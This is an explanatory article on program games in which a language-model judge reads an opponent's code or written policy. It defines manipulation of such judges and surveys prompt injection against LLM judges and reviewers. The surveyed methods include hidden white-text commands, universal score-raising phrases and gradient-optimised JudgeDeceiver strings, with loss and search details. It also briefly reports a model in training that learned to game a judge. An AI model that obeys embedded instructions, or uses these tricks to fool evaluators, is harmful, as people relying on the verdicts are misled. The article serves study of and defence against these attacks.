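# Source Text Written to Mislead an Opponent's Language-Model Judge

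## Games in which each player's model reads the other's source text

In a *program game*, or open-source game, each player submits a computer program or a written policy instead of choosing a move. Each submission can read the other and then makes its player's move. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s because they let two self-interested players cooperate where ordinary play would lead both to defect. In newer versions, a large language model reads the submissions, which gives each player a reason to write one that the opponent's model will misjudge.

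### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the program game

Most work on program games starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives it a computing setting, in which two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use (*cooperate*) or keep it closed (*defect*). Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. The table uses the traditional payoffs, which *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) also adopts, with Player 1's payoff first in each cell.

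| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defection gives player 1 more in either case, so it *dominates* cooperation, and player 1 does not need to guess what player 2 will do. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only *Nash equilibrium*, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing just their own. Talking beforehand does not help, because a player who promises to cooperate and is believed still gets 5 by breaking the promise and 3 by keeping it.

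*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) defines the program game on top of this base game. Player 1 submits a program p₁ and player 2 a program p₂. Each program takes the other as input and outputs a move, so player 1 plays p₁(p₂) and player 2 plays p₂(p₁). The players then receive the payoffs that the table assigns to those moves. A program that never finishes needs a default move, such as defection. Tennenholtz avoids such programs by allowing only those without loops.

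A *program equilibrium* is a pair of submissions from which no player gains by changing only their own. It is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game, in which players choose what to submit. Unlike in the base game, player 2's move can depend on what player 1 submitted, so a player who switches to defection may cause the other player to defect. Reading each other's source therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium.

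### Cooperation by exact match

The simplest cooperative program, the *exact-match program*, compares two files. It relies on John von Neumann's observation, which Tennenholtz takes as the starting point, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

```
if opponent_text == my_text:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If both players submit this program, both comparisons succeed, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If player 2 submits any other text, player 1's comparison fails and player 1's program defects. Player 2 then gets 1 if its own program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are less than 3, so player 2 has no reason to switch, and by symmetry neither does player 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, and it yields cooperation in a single round, without reputation or the threat of later retaliation.

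The program needs access to its own text. The rules of the game can supply it, or the programmer can use a *quine*, a program that reproduces its own source code. Oesterheld traces the exact-match idea back to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium and proved a much more general result, that matching programs can sustain any payoffs that some pair of moves, possibly random ones, would produce, provided that each player gets at least what the others cannot prevent them from getting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1. Two matching programs could also instruct player 1 to cooperate always and player 2 to cooperate half the time, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 4. Player 1 gets less than player 2 but would get no more than 1 by leaving this arrangement.

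All of this depends on both players submitting the same text, character for character. Suppose player 2 copies the program correctly but adds a blank space at the end. Both players' comparisons then fail, so both defect and get 1, even though the two programs follow the same policy. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that an added comment is enough to cause this, and that a C++ version and a Python version will defect against each other. A player could list several acceptable texts instead of one. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that somebody must then do all the reasoning in advance, outside the program, about whom to trust.

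An advantage of strict character-by-character comparison is that it doesn't interpret the text, so no wording can make it accept a defector. More flexible methods lose some of that protection. Theorists have designed programs that simulate the opponent, as in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), or that search for a proof that it will cooperate, as Barasz and colleagues propose. Having a language model read the source text is a third method, and a much less rigorous one.

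### Why use a language model as the reader?

A player wants to know whether the opponent's submission will cooperate, and many different texts describe the same cooperative policy. A language model can recognise that policy despite unfamiliar wording, a different programming language or a different program structure, so the two players do not need to have agreed on a text or been in contact.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured part of this ability. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models to predict, from the code alone, whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran the strategies to get the correct answers. To check that the models were following the code's logic rather than relying on names and comments, they removed the comments, masked the strategy names and, in the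 hardest version, replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right in 88.0% of cases with the strategy names masked and in 84.2% with every name replaced. Strategies that involve chance were harder to predict. The library's contributors had not written their code to deceive a reader, so the study did not test how well models read deceptive code.

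A harder task is to decide whether two programs behave identically on every possible input. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *EquiBench* that no algorithm can do this for all pairs of programs and always finish. A language model always gives an answer, but the answer may be wrong. Of the 17 models they tested on 2,400 pairs, the best reached 78.0% accuracy. Pairs that differed only in variable names were the easiest, with accuracy as high as 91.2%. The models also tended to judge programs different when their structure differed greatly but their behaviour was the same. In a program game, that error would lead a model to reject a cooperative opponent who writes in another style, which is a milder form of the exact-match program's weakness.

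Those results are from early 2025, and models have since improved considerably. On *SCRBench* (2026), a benchmark of code that has been rewritten several times in succession, the stronger models are nearly perfect at telling whether the code's behaviour has stayed the same. Weaker models become less accurate as the number of rewrites grows. Models still make mistakes, and *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) describes cases in which a model correctly focused on the behaviour of two programs but misread the property that determined the answer. The mistakes also vary between models. When the researchers gave difficult cases to two further models, Claude Opus resolved 17 that Gemini did not, and Gemini resolved 12 that Claude Opus did not.

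A language model can also read policies written in plain language, which compilers and proof checkers cannot process directly. Some contests already ask for such policies. In *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, for example, entrants publish their strategies for all to read. But plain language leaves more room for interpretation than code does. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models announce their intentions before each move in six repeated games. Some models treated the announcements as binding commitments, while others treated them as cheap talk, meaning nonbinding statements with no direct effect on payoffs. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. An announcement is weaker than a submission in a program game, since the player can still do something else. Even so, two models that disagree about what an announcement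 commits a player to may well disagree about a written policy.

### A system that responds to the opponent's written policy

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, built a learning method around a model that reads the other side's policy. They started from reinforcement learning, in which agents improve by trial and error. These agents usually store their policies in the parameters of a neural network, often millions of numbers that another agent can make little use of. Lin and colleagues replaced the networks with Python policies and had o4-mini read and write them.

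Two agents take turns. On each turn, one agent's model receives the other's current code and writes the best policy it can find in response. The system runs the new code in an isolated sandbox and passes any error messages back to the model. It then plays the two policies against each other for several episodes and passes back the moves and payoffs. An automatic optimiser uses both kinds of feedback to revise the model's prompt, and the model tries again. At the end, the system keeps the pair of policies with the highest combined payoff. The model reads the opponent's code while writing a policy, but the finished policies do not read each other, so the arrangement is not quite a program game.

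The method worked well on small problems. In three coordination games, where two agents each pick one of three actions and both receive the same payoff, the agents quickly settled on the best outcome. One of these games has a best payoff of 11 each and a penalty of 30 each for some mismatches, which makes experimenting risky. But in a grid world where two agents must collect food together, average performance swung widely and fell in the later stages.

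The agents' interests were aligned in all of these tests. Lin and colleagues note that sharing raw source code makes sense in fully cooperative settings, where nobody has an incentive to deceive (they also allow for zero-sum games in which a system plays against itself to find an equilibrium). The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in their paper only as a theoretical example, so their results show that a model can use an opponent's code, but not how well it does against a hostile author. In the game with the heavy penalty, both final policies contain comments addressed to the other agent. One comment states that the agent is matching the other's cooperation and includes a request to keep playing the same action, which was sincere and in both agents' interest. Because comments have no effect when code runs, the request could influence the game only through the model that reads it.

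### Judge and verdict

Lin and colleagues' model responds to a policy with a new policy. The Prisoner's Dilemma requires only a choice between two moves, so a simpler game is enough. Each player submits a *source text* and a *judge*. The source text is everything in the submission that the opponent can read, including code, comments, names, prompts and stated policies. The judge is a language model that reads the opponent's source text and returns a *verdict* of accept or reject. The player cooperates on accept and defects on reject. Neither judge sees the other's verdict before both moves are final. A real judge might return a probability or a page of reasoning, but the player would still have to turn that into one of the two moves.

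The judge's question is slightly circular. Whether player 2 will cooperate depends on how player 2's judge assesses player 1, which depends in turn on whether player 1 will cooperate. A reader can avoid this circularity by recognising the type of policy. A player who cooperates with anyone who cooperates on the same terms should accept a text that commits its author to the same policy.

In an honest match, player 1 submits a short Python program that sends the opponent's text to the judge, has the judge decide whether the opponent will cooperate with a player who cooperates in return, and acts on the verdict. Player 2 submits an English paragraph describing the same policy, along with a judge to carry it out. After the players exchange texts, player 1's judge finds in the paragraph a commitment whose condition player 1 meets, and returns accept. Player 2's judge follows the two branches of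 the Python program, determines that it cooperates with players like player 2, and also returns accept. Both players cooperate and get 3 each. Two exact-match programs this different in form would have defected, leaving each player with 1.

If the judges are always right, this pair of submissions is a program equilibrium. If a player switches to a text that defects, the other player's judge rejects it, and the player who switched earns 1 instead of 3. But if player 1's judge misreads the English paragraph and returns reject, player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates, and player 2 earns 0 although both players were honest.

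A dishonest player 2 would submit a text that always defects, and would choose its code, comments, names or prose to make player 1's judge return "accept". If this works, player 2 gets a payoff of 5 and player 1 gets 0. Player 2 can mislead the judge about what the submission does, or address the judge directly and try to steer its verdict.

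## What counts as manipulating a judge

In *DanielLC's Shortform*, the forum user DanielLC gave an early, plain description of how to steer a judge. Programmers had already held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with visible source code, and DanielLC suggested repeating it with language-model prompts instead of programs. DanielLC thought the winning trick would be a prompt that defects but "gets taken as instructions to cooperate" when it appears inside the opponent's prompt. The opponent's model would obey the text even though the opponent's prompt labeled it as the other player's and not as instructions.

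Almost everyone would readily call this manipulation. It is less clear whether a true comment that helps the judge counts, or flattery in a program that really does cooperate.

### The verdict gap

A source text is *manipulative* if it wins a verdict that the submission's actual behaviour would not earn from an accurate reader.

The actual behaviour is the move the submission makes in this match, which anyone can observe by running it. The accurate reader uses the same rule for accepting opponents as the judge's player, and differs from the judge only in that it is never wrong about what the submission will do. This reader has to know the whole program. Duclaux and colleagues also model a weaker kind of transparency, in which each program receives a belief about its opponent. The opponent's real program determines this belief, but several programs may fit it. A cooperator and a defector could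 then look identical, and even a perfect reasoner would sometimes accept the defector.

The word "wins" excludes text that misleads the judge by accident. The misleading feature must be there *because* it misleads, either because an author knowingly included it or because an automatic search kept the version that scored best. Automatic search is included because Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that AI systems can learn to manipulate people without any designer intending it.

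Carroll and colleagues describe four things a definition of manipulation might refer to: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each is hard to measure. Measuring harm, for example, requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and people change their minds for many reasons. The comparison is much easier in a program game, because the submission's behaviour determines which verdict it should have received.

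The definition does not imply that manipulation is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) suggests that trickery in games and athletic contests may not be wrong at all, and a tournament could allow manipulative text for the same reason.

### What the definition leaves out

An honest explanation does not manipulate the judge, since it leads the judge to the verdict that an accurate reader would reach. The same is true of a conditional offer or threat that the submission will carry out. Suppose player 2's policy is to cooperate half the time with an opponent who always cooperates, and to defect against everyone else. These terms favour player 2 but still leave player 1 better off than mutual defection. If player 1's rule is to accept any terms that beat mutual defection, an accurate reader would accept, so a judge that accepts has not been misled.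 Some philosophers might well still object to player 2's terms, because they treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion.

Ambiguity and bugs can both mislead a judge by accident. If player 2's policy is to cooperate with "reasonable" opponents, its behavior depends on how player 2's own model interprets the word, and player 1's judge may predict a more generous interpretation. A programmer may also intend to write a cooperative strategy, reverse a condition by mistake, and describe the program as they believe it works. Player 1 loses as much from these accidents as from deliberate deception, so a judge needs protection from both. Neither author has manipulated anyone, but player 2 would be doing so if they noticed that the bug fools judges and left it in.

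Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, judge the credibility of a statement about the speaker's plans by two properties. A statement is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants it to be believed only when it is true, and *self-committing* if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "I will cooperate" has neither property, because a defector also wants to be believed, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. It is therefore an empty promise that tells the listener nothing.

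In a program game, the listener can check a promise to cooperate against the code, which isn't possible before an ordinary game. A comment that promises cooperation above code that defects therefore falsely describes something the judge can read. The comment counts as manipulation only if it leads the judge to accept, and is otherwise an attempt at manipulation.

A text can try to manipulate a judge without succeeding. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, most of whom discussed public policy, finance or health with a model that was advocating one side. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. The study tested people rather than language-model judges, but its result is a good reason not to measure the damage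 a submission does by counting its suspicious phrases.

### Five hard cases

A comment that changes the judge's verdict is not manipulative if it brings the verdict closer to what the program does. For example, a judge might reject a cooperative program that contains a complicated loop, then accept it after the author adds a comment that correctly explains the loop.

**Flattery in a cooperative program.** Suppose the author praises the judge's wisdom instead of explaining the loop, and this also works. The program deserved acceptance, so the text is not manipulative under the verdict-gap definition. Many people would disagree. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation is always harmful as a process, even when the outcome isn't bad, because it circumvents the target's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that most people think manipulation can wrong someone who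 benefits from it.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) describes a close parallel in academic publishing, where authors who suspect that reviewers are handing their work to a language model hide prompts in their papers. According to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), the machine-learning conference ICLR classifies hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct. The rule concerns the method, so it applies even when a paper deserves acceptance.

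A rule about methods makes sense for an organiser, who can enforce it without judging what each submission deserves. For a player, the damage comes from accepting a defector, and the verdict gap tracks that damage directly. The flattery can still do harm, because if it sways the judge for a cooperator, it may also sway the judge for a defector. Whether honest players gain from such appeals overall depends on how everyone else responds.

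**A claim can become true because the judge believes it.** Suppose player 2 cooperates exactly when it expects player 1's judge to accept, and its expectations are always right. If the judge accepts, both players cooperate and each get 3. If the judge rejects, both defect and each get 1. The judge is therefore correct whether it predicts cooperation and accepts or predicts defection and rejects.

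Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a prediction a *fixed point* if it is still accurate after the predictor has made it. In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability *p* of a bank run, and readers react by withdrawing money or leaving it in. The probability then becomes

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

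Predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true exactly. A prediction of 50% does not, because it lowers the probability to 47.6%. Accuracy alone therefore does not determine which of the three accurate predictions the AI should publish.

If player 2 adds a comment that moves the judge from one correct verdict to the other, the verdict still matches what the program does. The comment resembles a self-committing promise, and both players gain from it. Player 1 can also remove the ambiguity by asking the judge whether the submission would cooperate *if accepted*. The answer is then yes for player 2 and no for a program that always defects. DanielLC had a similar circular policy in mind, which would cooperate only with players whose cooperation depends on expecting it in return. Two programs trying to predict each other this way could loop forever and crash, but DanielLC hoped that language models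 would not.

**Text that dictates the output.** A judge might work out that a submission defects and still return "accept" because a sentence in the submission reads like an order to do so. This counts as manipulation because the definition concerns the judge's verdict, not its beliefs. It is not deception in the usual sense, since the judge has no false belief about the submission. The closest human example is the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a hidden message makes people buy a drink without giving them any reason to.

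A judge would resist such text if it reliably separated instructions from data. *ASIDE* (2025) measures this ability by placing an unrelated command either among a model's instructions or in the data it has to process. A model scores well if it carries out the command among the instructions but ignores the one in the data. Labels alone do not guarantee this separation, because models infer who is speaking largely from how a text sounds, even when its label contradicts the style (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, 2026).

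**Accurate code that is hard to follow.** The author of a defecting program can spread the decision across so many functions that the judge loses track and accepts. This is manipulative even if every comment is true or there are no comments, because an accurate reader would not have lost track. If the author of a cooperating program writes in the same tangled style, accepting it is not a mistake, and the main risk is that the judge wrongly rejects it. This kind of manipulation is the hardest to prove in practice, because many programmers write tangled code without meaning to.

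### A deletion test for code

A simple experiment can show part of what influenced a judge's verdict on code. The tester removes everything that does not affect execution, has the judge evaluate the remaining code, and compares the new verdict with the original. Comments can be deleted, but names have to be replaced with meaningless ones because the code needs them. Researchers already use this method to see how much models depend on comments and names.

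The two versions behave identically, so a change of verdict must come from the material the tester removed or from randomness in the judge. Repeating each reading several times helps rule out randomness. To tell whether the material's influence was good or bad, the tester also needs to know what the submission does.

| Verdict on full text | Verdict on stripped text | If the submission defects | If the submission cooperates |
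|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Reject | Comments or names misled the judge | Comments or names helped an honest player |
| Accept | Accept | The judge misread the code itself | The judge was right both times |
| Reject | Accept | Comments or names gave the defector away | Comments or names caused a wrongful rejection |
| Reject | Reject | The judge was right both times | The judge misread the code itself |

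A true comment and flattery both fall in the top right cell, so the test gives the same result for both. It also misses tangled code, because the tangled code itself runs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some of their agents to use deception where it helped, including by misleading opponents through the "presentation or logic" of their code. Of these two, the deletion test can expose only tricks of presentation.

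In program games, a submission may read its own text, so removing comments can change its move. Deleting one comment from an exact-match program, for example, can turn cooperation into defection. The tester must therefore make sure that the stripped program still makes the same move.

### Why the test fails for written policies

A submission may also contain a prompt. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* mentions program games in which the programs are prompts that people write and language models interpret. The player's own model follows the prompt and the opponent's judge reads it, so each instruction to the model is also a message to the judge.

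A policy might begin, "This agent values trust and never betrays a partner who extends it." The sentence may reassure the judge, but it may also make the player's own model more likely to cooperate. If a tester deletes it and the judge changes its verdict, the new verdict could be correct, because the agent's behaviour may have changed too. Unlike a code comment, which usually has no effect on behaviour, any part of the policy may affect what the agent does.

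Human institutions have documents of this kind. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) gives the example of one company reading another's bylaws. Bylaws bind the company that adopts them and also influence what outsiders expect of it.

A tester could run the agent with and without the sentence and compare its moves. If the moves stay the same in every trial but the verdict changes, the sentence was probably acting only as a message. This evidence is much weaker than the guarantee for code, because the sentence might still affect the agent's moves against an opponent the tester did not try.

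### Is all persuasive policy text manipulative?

If any sentence in a policy can sway the judge, one might conclude that every persuasive policy is manipulative. The argument goes as follows.

1. The judge reads the whole policy, so any sentence in it can influence the verdict.
2. Many different wordings would lead the player's own model to behave in the same way.
3. An author who wants to be accepted chooses the wording that the judge is most likely to accept.
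4. Wordings that lead to the same behaviour give the judge the same evidence about that behaviour, so the author's choice among them gives the judge no additional reason to accept.
5. Influencing someone without regard to whether the method reveals reasons is manipulation.
6. Persuasive policy text is therefore manipulation.

The fifth step follows an account by the philosopher Michael Klenk, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, and can be disputed. The encyclopedia points out that someone who dresses up for a job interview is trying to make an impression without offering much of a reason, and that it would be odd to call this manipulation.

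The fourth step is weaker because it holds only for an accurate reader, who understands every wording equally well, and real judges make mistakes. "Do not defect against an opponent who would not refuse to cooperate" describes the same behaviour as "Cooperate with an opponent who would cooperate", but a judge is more likely to misread it. A cooperative author who tries both and keeps the one the judge accepts has also kept the one the judge understands, so accurate persuasion of this kind improves verdicts.

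An author cannot justify a misleading wording by saying that every policy needs some wording. People defend "nudges", which steer choices through the way they are presented, on similar grounds. A surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, and patients are more likely to choose it if they hear that 90% survive than that 10% die. The encyclopedia answers with the example of a crowded train, where passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another but still have no excuse for shoving a rival out of the door. The author has to argue instead that the wording makes the verdict more accurate.

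That defence is available only to authors whose policies deserve acceptance, and the judge doesn't know in advance who they are. Farrell and Rabin describe a job applicant, Sally, who wants a demanding job whatever her ability. The employer learns nothing from her claim to have high ability, because she would make it in any case. A warm sentence about trust is just as uninformative if a defector can include it and still defect. But an instruction to cooperate with anyone who would cooperate in return is informative if the player's own model obeys it and nothing else in the policy overrides it. A defector who copied it would end up cooperating, so the judge has a reason to be persuaded by it.

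## Instructions embedded in the text being judged

Player 2's source text can contain instructions for player 1's judge. An *embedded instruction* is one that the judge obeys instead of treating as evidence of what player 2 will do. Player 2 can put it in a policy, a code comment, a variable name or text that the program never uses. Security researchers call this technique *prompt injection*.

Most of the evidence comes from judges that grade essays, compare chatbot answers or review scientific papers. In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) selected 45 of 863 works for close review, and eight of those describe attacks on a judge. In two of the eight, the attacker corrupts the judge's training or scoring rules in advance. In the other six, the attacker manipulates the text the judge reads, which is all that player 2 can do. None of them involves a program game.

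### How a judge comes to obey the opponent

A judge produces its verdict in four steps:

1. Player 1's software starts a prompt with player 1's instructions, which state the question, the rule for accepting opponents and the format of the answer.
2. It inserts player 2's source text, usually with a label or a marker on either side.
3. It converts everything into one sequence of *tokens*, the words and word fragments that the model processes.
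4. The model calculates how likely each possible next token is, given all the tokens so far, and adds one. It repeats this until it has written a verdict.

*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same arrangement for judges that pick the best of several answers, where the question and all the answers go into one prompt. If *c* is player 1's instructions and *x* is player 2's text, the judge accepts with probability P(accept | *c*, *x*). Player 2 can search for an *x* that makes this probability high.

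A language model treats both *c* and *x* as tokens that affect the next token in the same way, whereas an exact-match program only compares texts. The labels around *x* are tokens too, so they do not guarantee that the model keeps instructions and data apart. Developers also train models to follow instructions, and *Too Easily Fooled?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that embedded instructions exploit this training. Player 1 cannot avoid the problem by using a model without this training, because the judge needs it to follow player 1's own instructions.

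Program games make the problem harder in one respect, because a written policy is full of legitimate commands. The judge has to work out which of them are meant for player 2's model and which are meant for the judge. In a student essay, by contrast, a command to the reader looks out of place, so a judge could treat any command there as suspicious.

### Three aims

The most direct instructions **dictate the verdict** by telling the judge to skip its task and return a particular answer. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (2025) studies a version of this in which the text forces an evaluator to mark an answer as correct, whatever the correct answer is.

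Player 2 can also try to **change the criteria**, so that the judge still assesses the submission but by rules that favour player 2. Player 2 might redefine cooperation so that a defecting program qualifies, or present the match as a software test in which "accept" is the expected output. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an attack in which small edits to a judge's scoring rules reduced its accuracy by up to 27.9% on questions about harmlessness. Independent evaluators rated the edited rules more highly than the originals. Unlike that attacker, player 2 cannot edit the judge's real rules and can only claim, in the submitted text, that they have changed.

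The third aim is to **extract private information**, such as the judge's instructions or a list of texts it accepts. This helps little in a one-shot game, because player 2 sees nothing that the judge writes until both moves are final. It is more useful if the players meet again or if player 2 can query the judge before submitting, because player 2 could then fit its next text to what it has learned about the judge.

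An injection's success rate depends on its aim. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested several kinds of injection against five models that generate compliance documents. On GPT-4o, a model from 2024, attempts to override the task succeeded in 30% of trials and attempts to extract information in 40%. On the much newer Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 0% and 2%. Averaged across all kinds of attack, the success rate was 55.8% on GPT-4o, 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5, and between 84% and 90% on the other three models, which were small and open. Attacks that aimed to falsify the document's content succeeded every time on GPT-4o, so a model that often ignores an injected order can still pass on a false statement. The comparison with a judge is loose because these models were writing documents rather than giving verdicts.

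### Commands written by hand

Guo and colleagues tested the simplest kind of command on questions that no model should get wrong. They made PDF files with one or two sums, such as 1 + 2, in multiple-choice or true/false form. At the top of some files they added a sentence telling the model to skip the question and give a particular answer. In some of these files the sentence was black, and in others it was white, which made it invisible to a human reader.

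White text misled mainly GPT-4o. On a single multiple-choice question, GPT-4o gave whichever letter the hidden sentence named, including two letters that were not among the options. DeepSeek-V3 ignored the white sentence on the same question but followed the black one every time. The three models that reason before answering were more resistant, and OpenAI's o3 was the most resistant of all. But when a visible sentence told the models to call a correct sum false, o3 was the only one of the six that gave the right answer. (Gemini 2.5 Flash had already called the sum false without any injected sentence.)

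The visible sentence is the closer parallel to a program game, because hiding text protects an author from human readers but not from a judge that receives the raw source text. The study used only four small sets of questions, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often they would happen elsewhere.

Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, with a decision closer to the judge's. They asked 13 models to review scientific papers, scoring each paper out of 35 and converting the score into a decision. The full set had 200 documents, including 125 rejected papers and 30 conference templates with no scientific content. The researchers added tiny white text to the last page, using 15 strategies. They expected the models to resist a plain command, so many of their texts imitated a finished review's format or presented the review as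 a debugging exercise.

The most effective strategies reversed up to 86% of decisions on some open models. On Mistral Small, one strategy raised the average score by almost 14 points, enough to move a paper from 8, a clear rejection, to 22, a weak acceptance. Alibaba's Qwen3 was barely affected, although it is about the same size as Google's Gemma 3, which was among the most vulnerable. GPT-5 was also almost unaffected, while scores from its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, rose by up to 1.8 points. The attack worked on the weaker models even though the researchers had put the reviewing instructions in the system prompt, a separate part of the input reserved for the operator, and the paper in the user's part.

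Even simple text can mislead a judge model. In *LongPIBench* (2026), each of six kinds of hand-written injection succeeded every time against one model in a paper-review task, where the attacker's goal came about by chance in only 3% of cases. Some authors have put hidden prompts in real papers, and *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) mentions a July 2025 audit that found them in 18 preprints.

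### Short phrases that raise any score

The judge can recognise and refuse a hand-written command, but some phrases raise scores without giving a recognisable order. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for *universal* phrases of this kind, which an author can attach to any text regardless of its quality.

Their search builds a phrase one word at a time. It tries every word in an English word list, keeps the one that most increases the average score of a set of sample texts, and then chooses each later word in the same way. The researchers ran the search on FlanT5-xl, a small open model, using only 40 machine-written summaries or 24 dialogue responses. They then tested the phrases on other texts.

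Four-word phrases raised the average score for overall quality from 2.93 to 4.63 out of 5 for dialogue responses and from 3.73 to 4.74 for summaries. The phrases had much less effect when the judge had to say which of two texts was better, raising the average probability of preferring the altered text from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that comparisons are harder to manipulate because a phrase has to work against every possible rival text.

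Al Masoud and colleagues also tried the phrases on Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, three larger models that the search had not used. The detailed results are more mixed than their claim that the phrases made these models consistently give maximum scores. The phrases worked very well on all three when the models rated how naturally a response continued a conversation. They worked less well when the stronger models rated overall quality, and results for summaries varied.

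Al Masoud and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Zhao and others in which judges gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer to a question was correct. A single punctuation mark, or a stock phrase that typically opens a worked solution, got judges to mark an otherwise empty answer as correct in up to 80–90% of cases. In one experiment, a model being trained against such a judge arrived at this trick without help and began to submit almost nothing else. The judges apparently solved the question themselves instead of checking the submitted answer. A judge in a program game has no separate question to solve, since the submission contains everything needed for the verdict, so this failure may not carry over.

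### Strings optimised against a known model

An attacker who has a copy of the judge's model can search for an effective injection far more efficiently. *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents JudgeDeceiver, a method for attacking judges that choose the best of several answers. The attacker knows the question and the judge's prompt but not the rival answers or the order in which the judge will see them. The method therefore uses GPT-3.5 to write stand-in rivals and searches for a string that makes the judge choose the attacker's answer over them in every position.

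The search needs a number to minimise, called the *loss*. For an added string δ, it is

L(δ) = α L₁(δ) + β L₂(δ) + λ L₃(δ).

L₁ is −log P(target sentence | input, δ), where the target sentence says the attacker's answer is best. It falls as the judge becomes more likely to write that sentence. L₂ is the same quantity for the single token that names the winning answer. L₃ measures how improbable the string is under a language model, because some defences reject gibberish. The weights α, β and λ set the importance of each part.

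The search starts from 20 copies of an ordinary word. The method uses the gradient of the loss, which estimates how the loss would respond to small changes, to find promising replacements for each token. It calculates the actual loss for a random batch of these replacements, keeps the best and repeats, up to 600 times. Once the string beats one set of stand-in rivals in every position, the method adds another set. The finished string may make no sense to a person.

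The first version of the JudgeDeceiver paper, from March 2024, reported average success rates between 88% and 93% on two open models and 20 questions. Hand-written text succeeded about 10% of the time on one model and 20% on the other. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the hand-written example is a sentence praising the answer and doesn't instruct the judge to do anything. Surveys often cite another JudgeDeceiver result, a success rate of 89–99%. Al Masoud and colleagues attribute it to tests on four open models, in which the best hand-written text succeeded about 40% of the time.

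Player 2 may not know which model player 1 uses, but a string optimised on one model sometimes works on another, perhaps because the two had similar training data and designs. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, JudgeDeceiver strings optimised on the open model Llama 3 8B succeeded 79% of the time against GPT-4 and 88% against Claude 3 Sonnet. Both target models date from 2023–24, and there are no comparable results for judges built on late-2026 models.

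Computing gradients requires access to a model's weights, but other search methods need only its answers. In *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025), an attacking model adds a hidden instruction to a paper and submits it to a stand-in reviewer. It uses each review to improve the instruction until the stand-in gives the paper a 10. The attacker doesn't need to contact the real reviewer during the search.

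### The author's text and the judge's prompt

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) compares hand-written attacks with attacks found by search, using the same judges. It also distinguishes a *content author*, who can change only the text under review, from a *system-prompt* attacker, who can alter the judge's instructions. Player 2 is a content author.

The researchers tried four strategies on five models and four tasks, with 50 texts for each combination. The first strategy was a plain command. The second put a run of long, rare words before the command, an idea from the winner of a public contest to write essays that make model judges disagree. The third began with relevant material, then broke the format to introduce the command. The fourth used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of texts and keeps those that work best. They counted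 an attack as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or changed the result of a comparison.

| Strategy | Success from the author's text | Success from the judge's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 42.3% | 58.7% |
| Rare words, then a command | 35.7% | 47.2% |
| Relevant material, a break, then a command | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| Genetic search | 53.2% | 68.5% |

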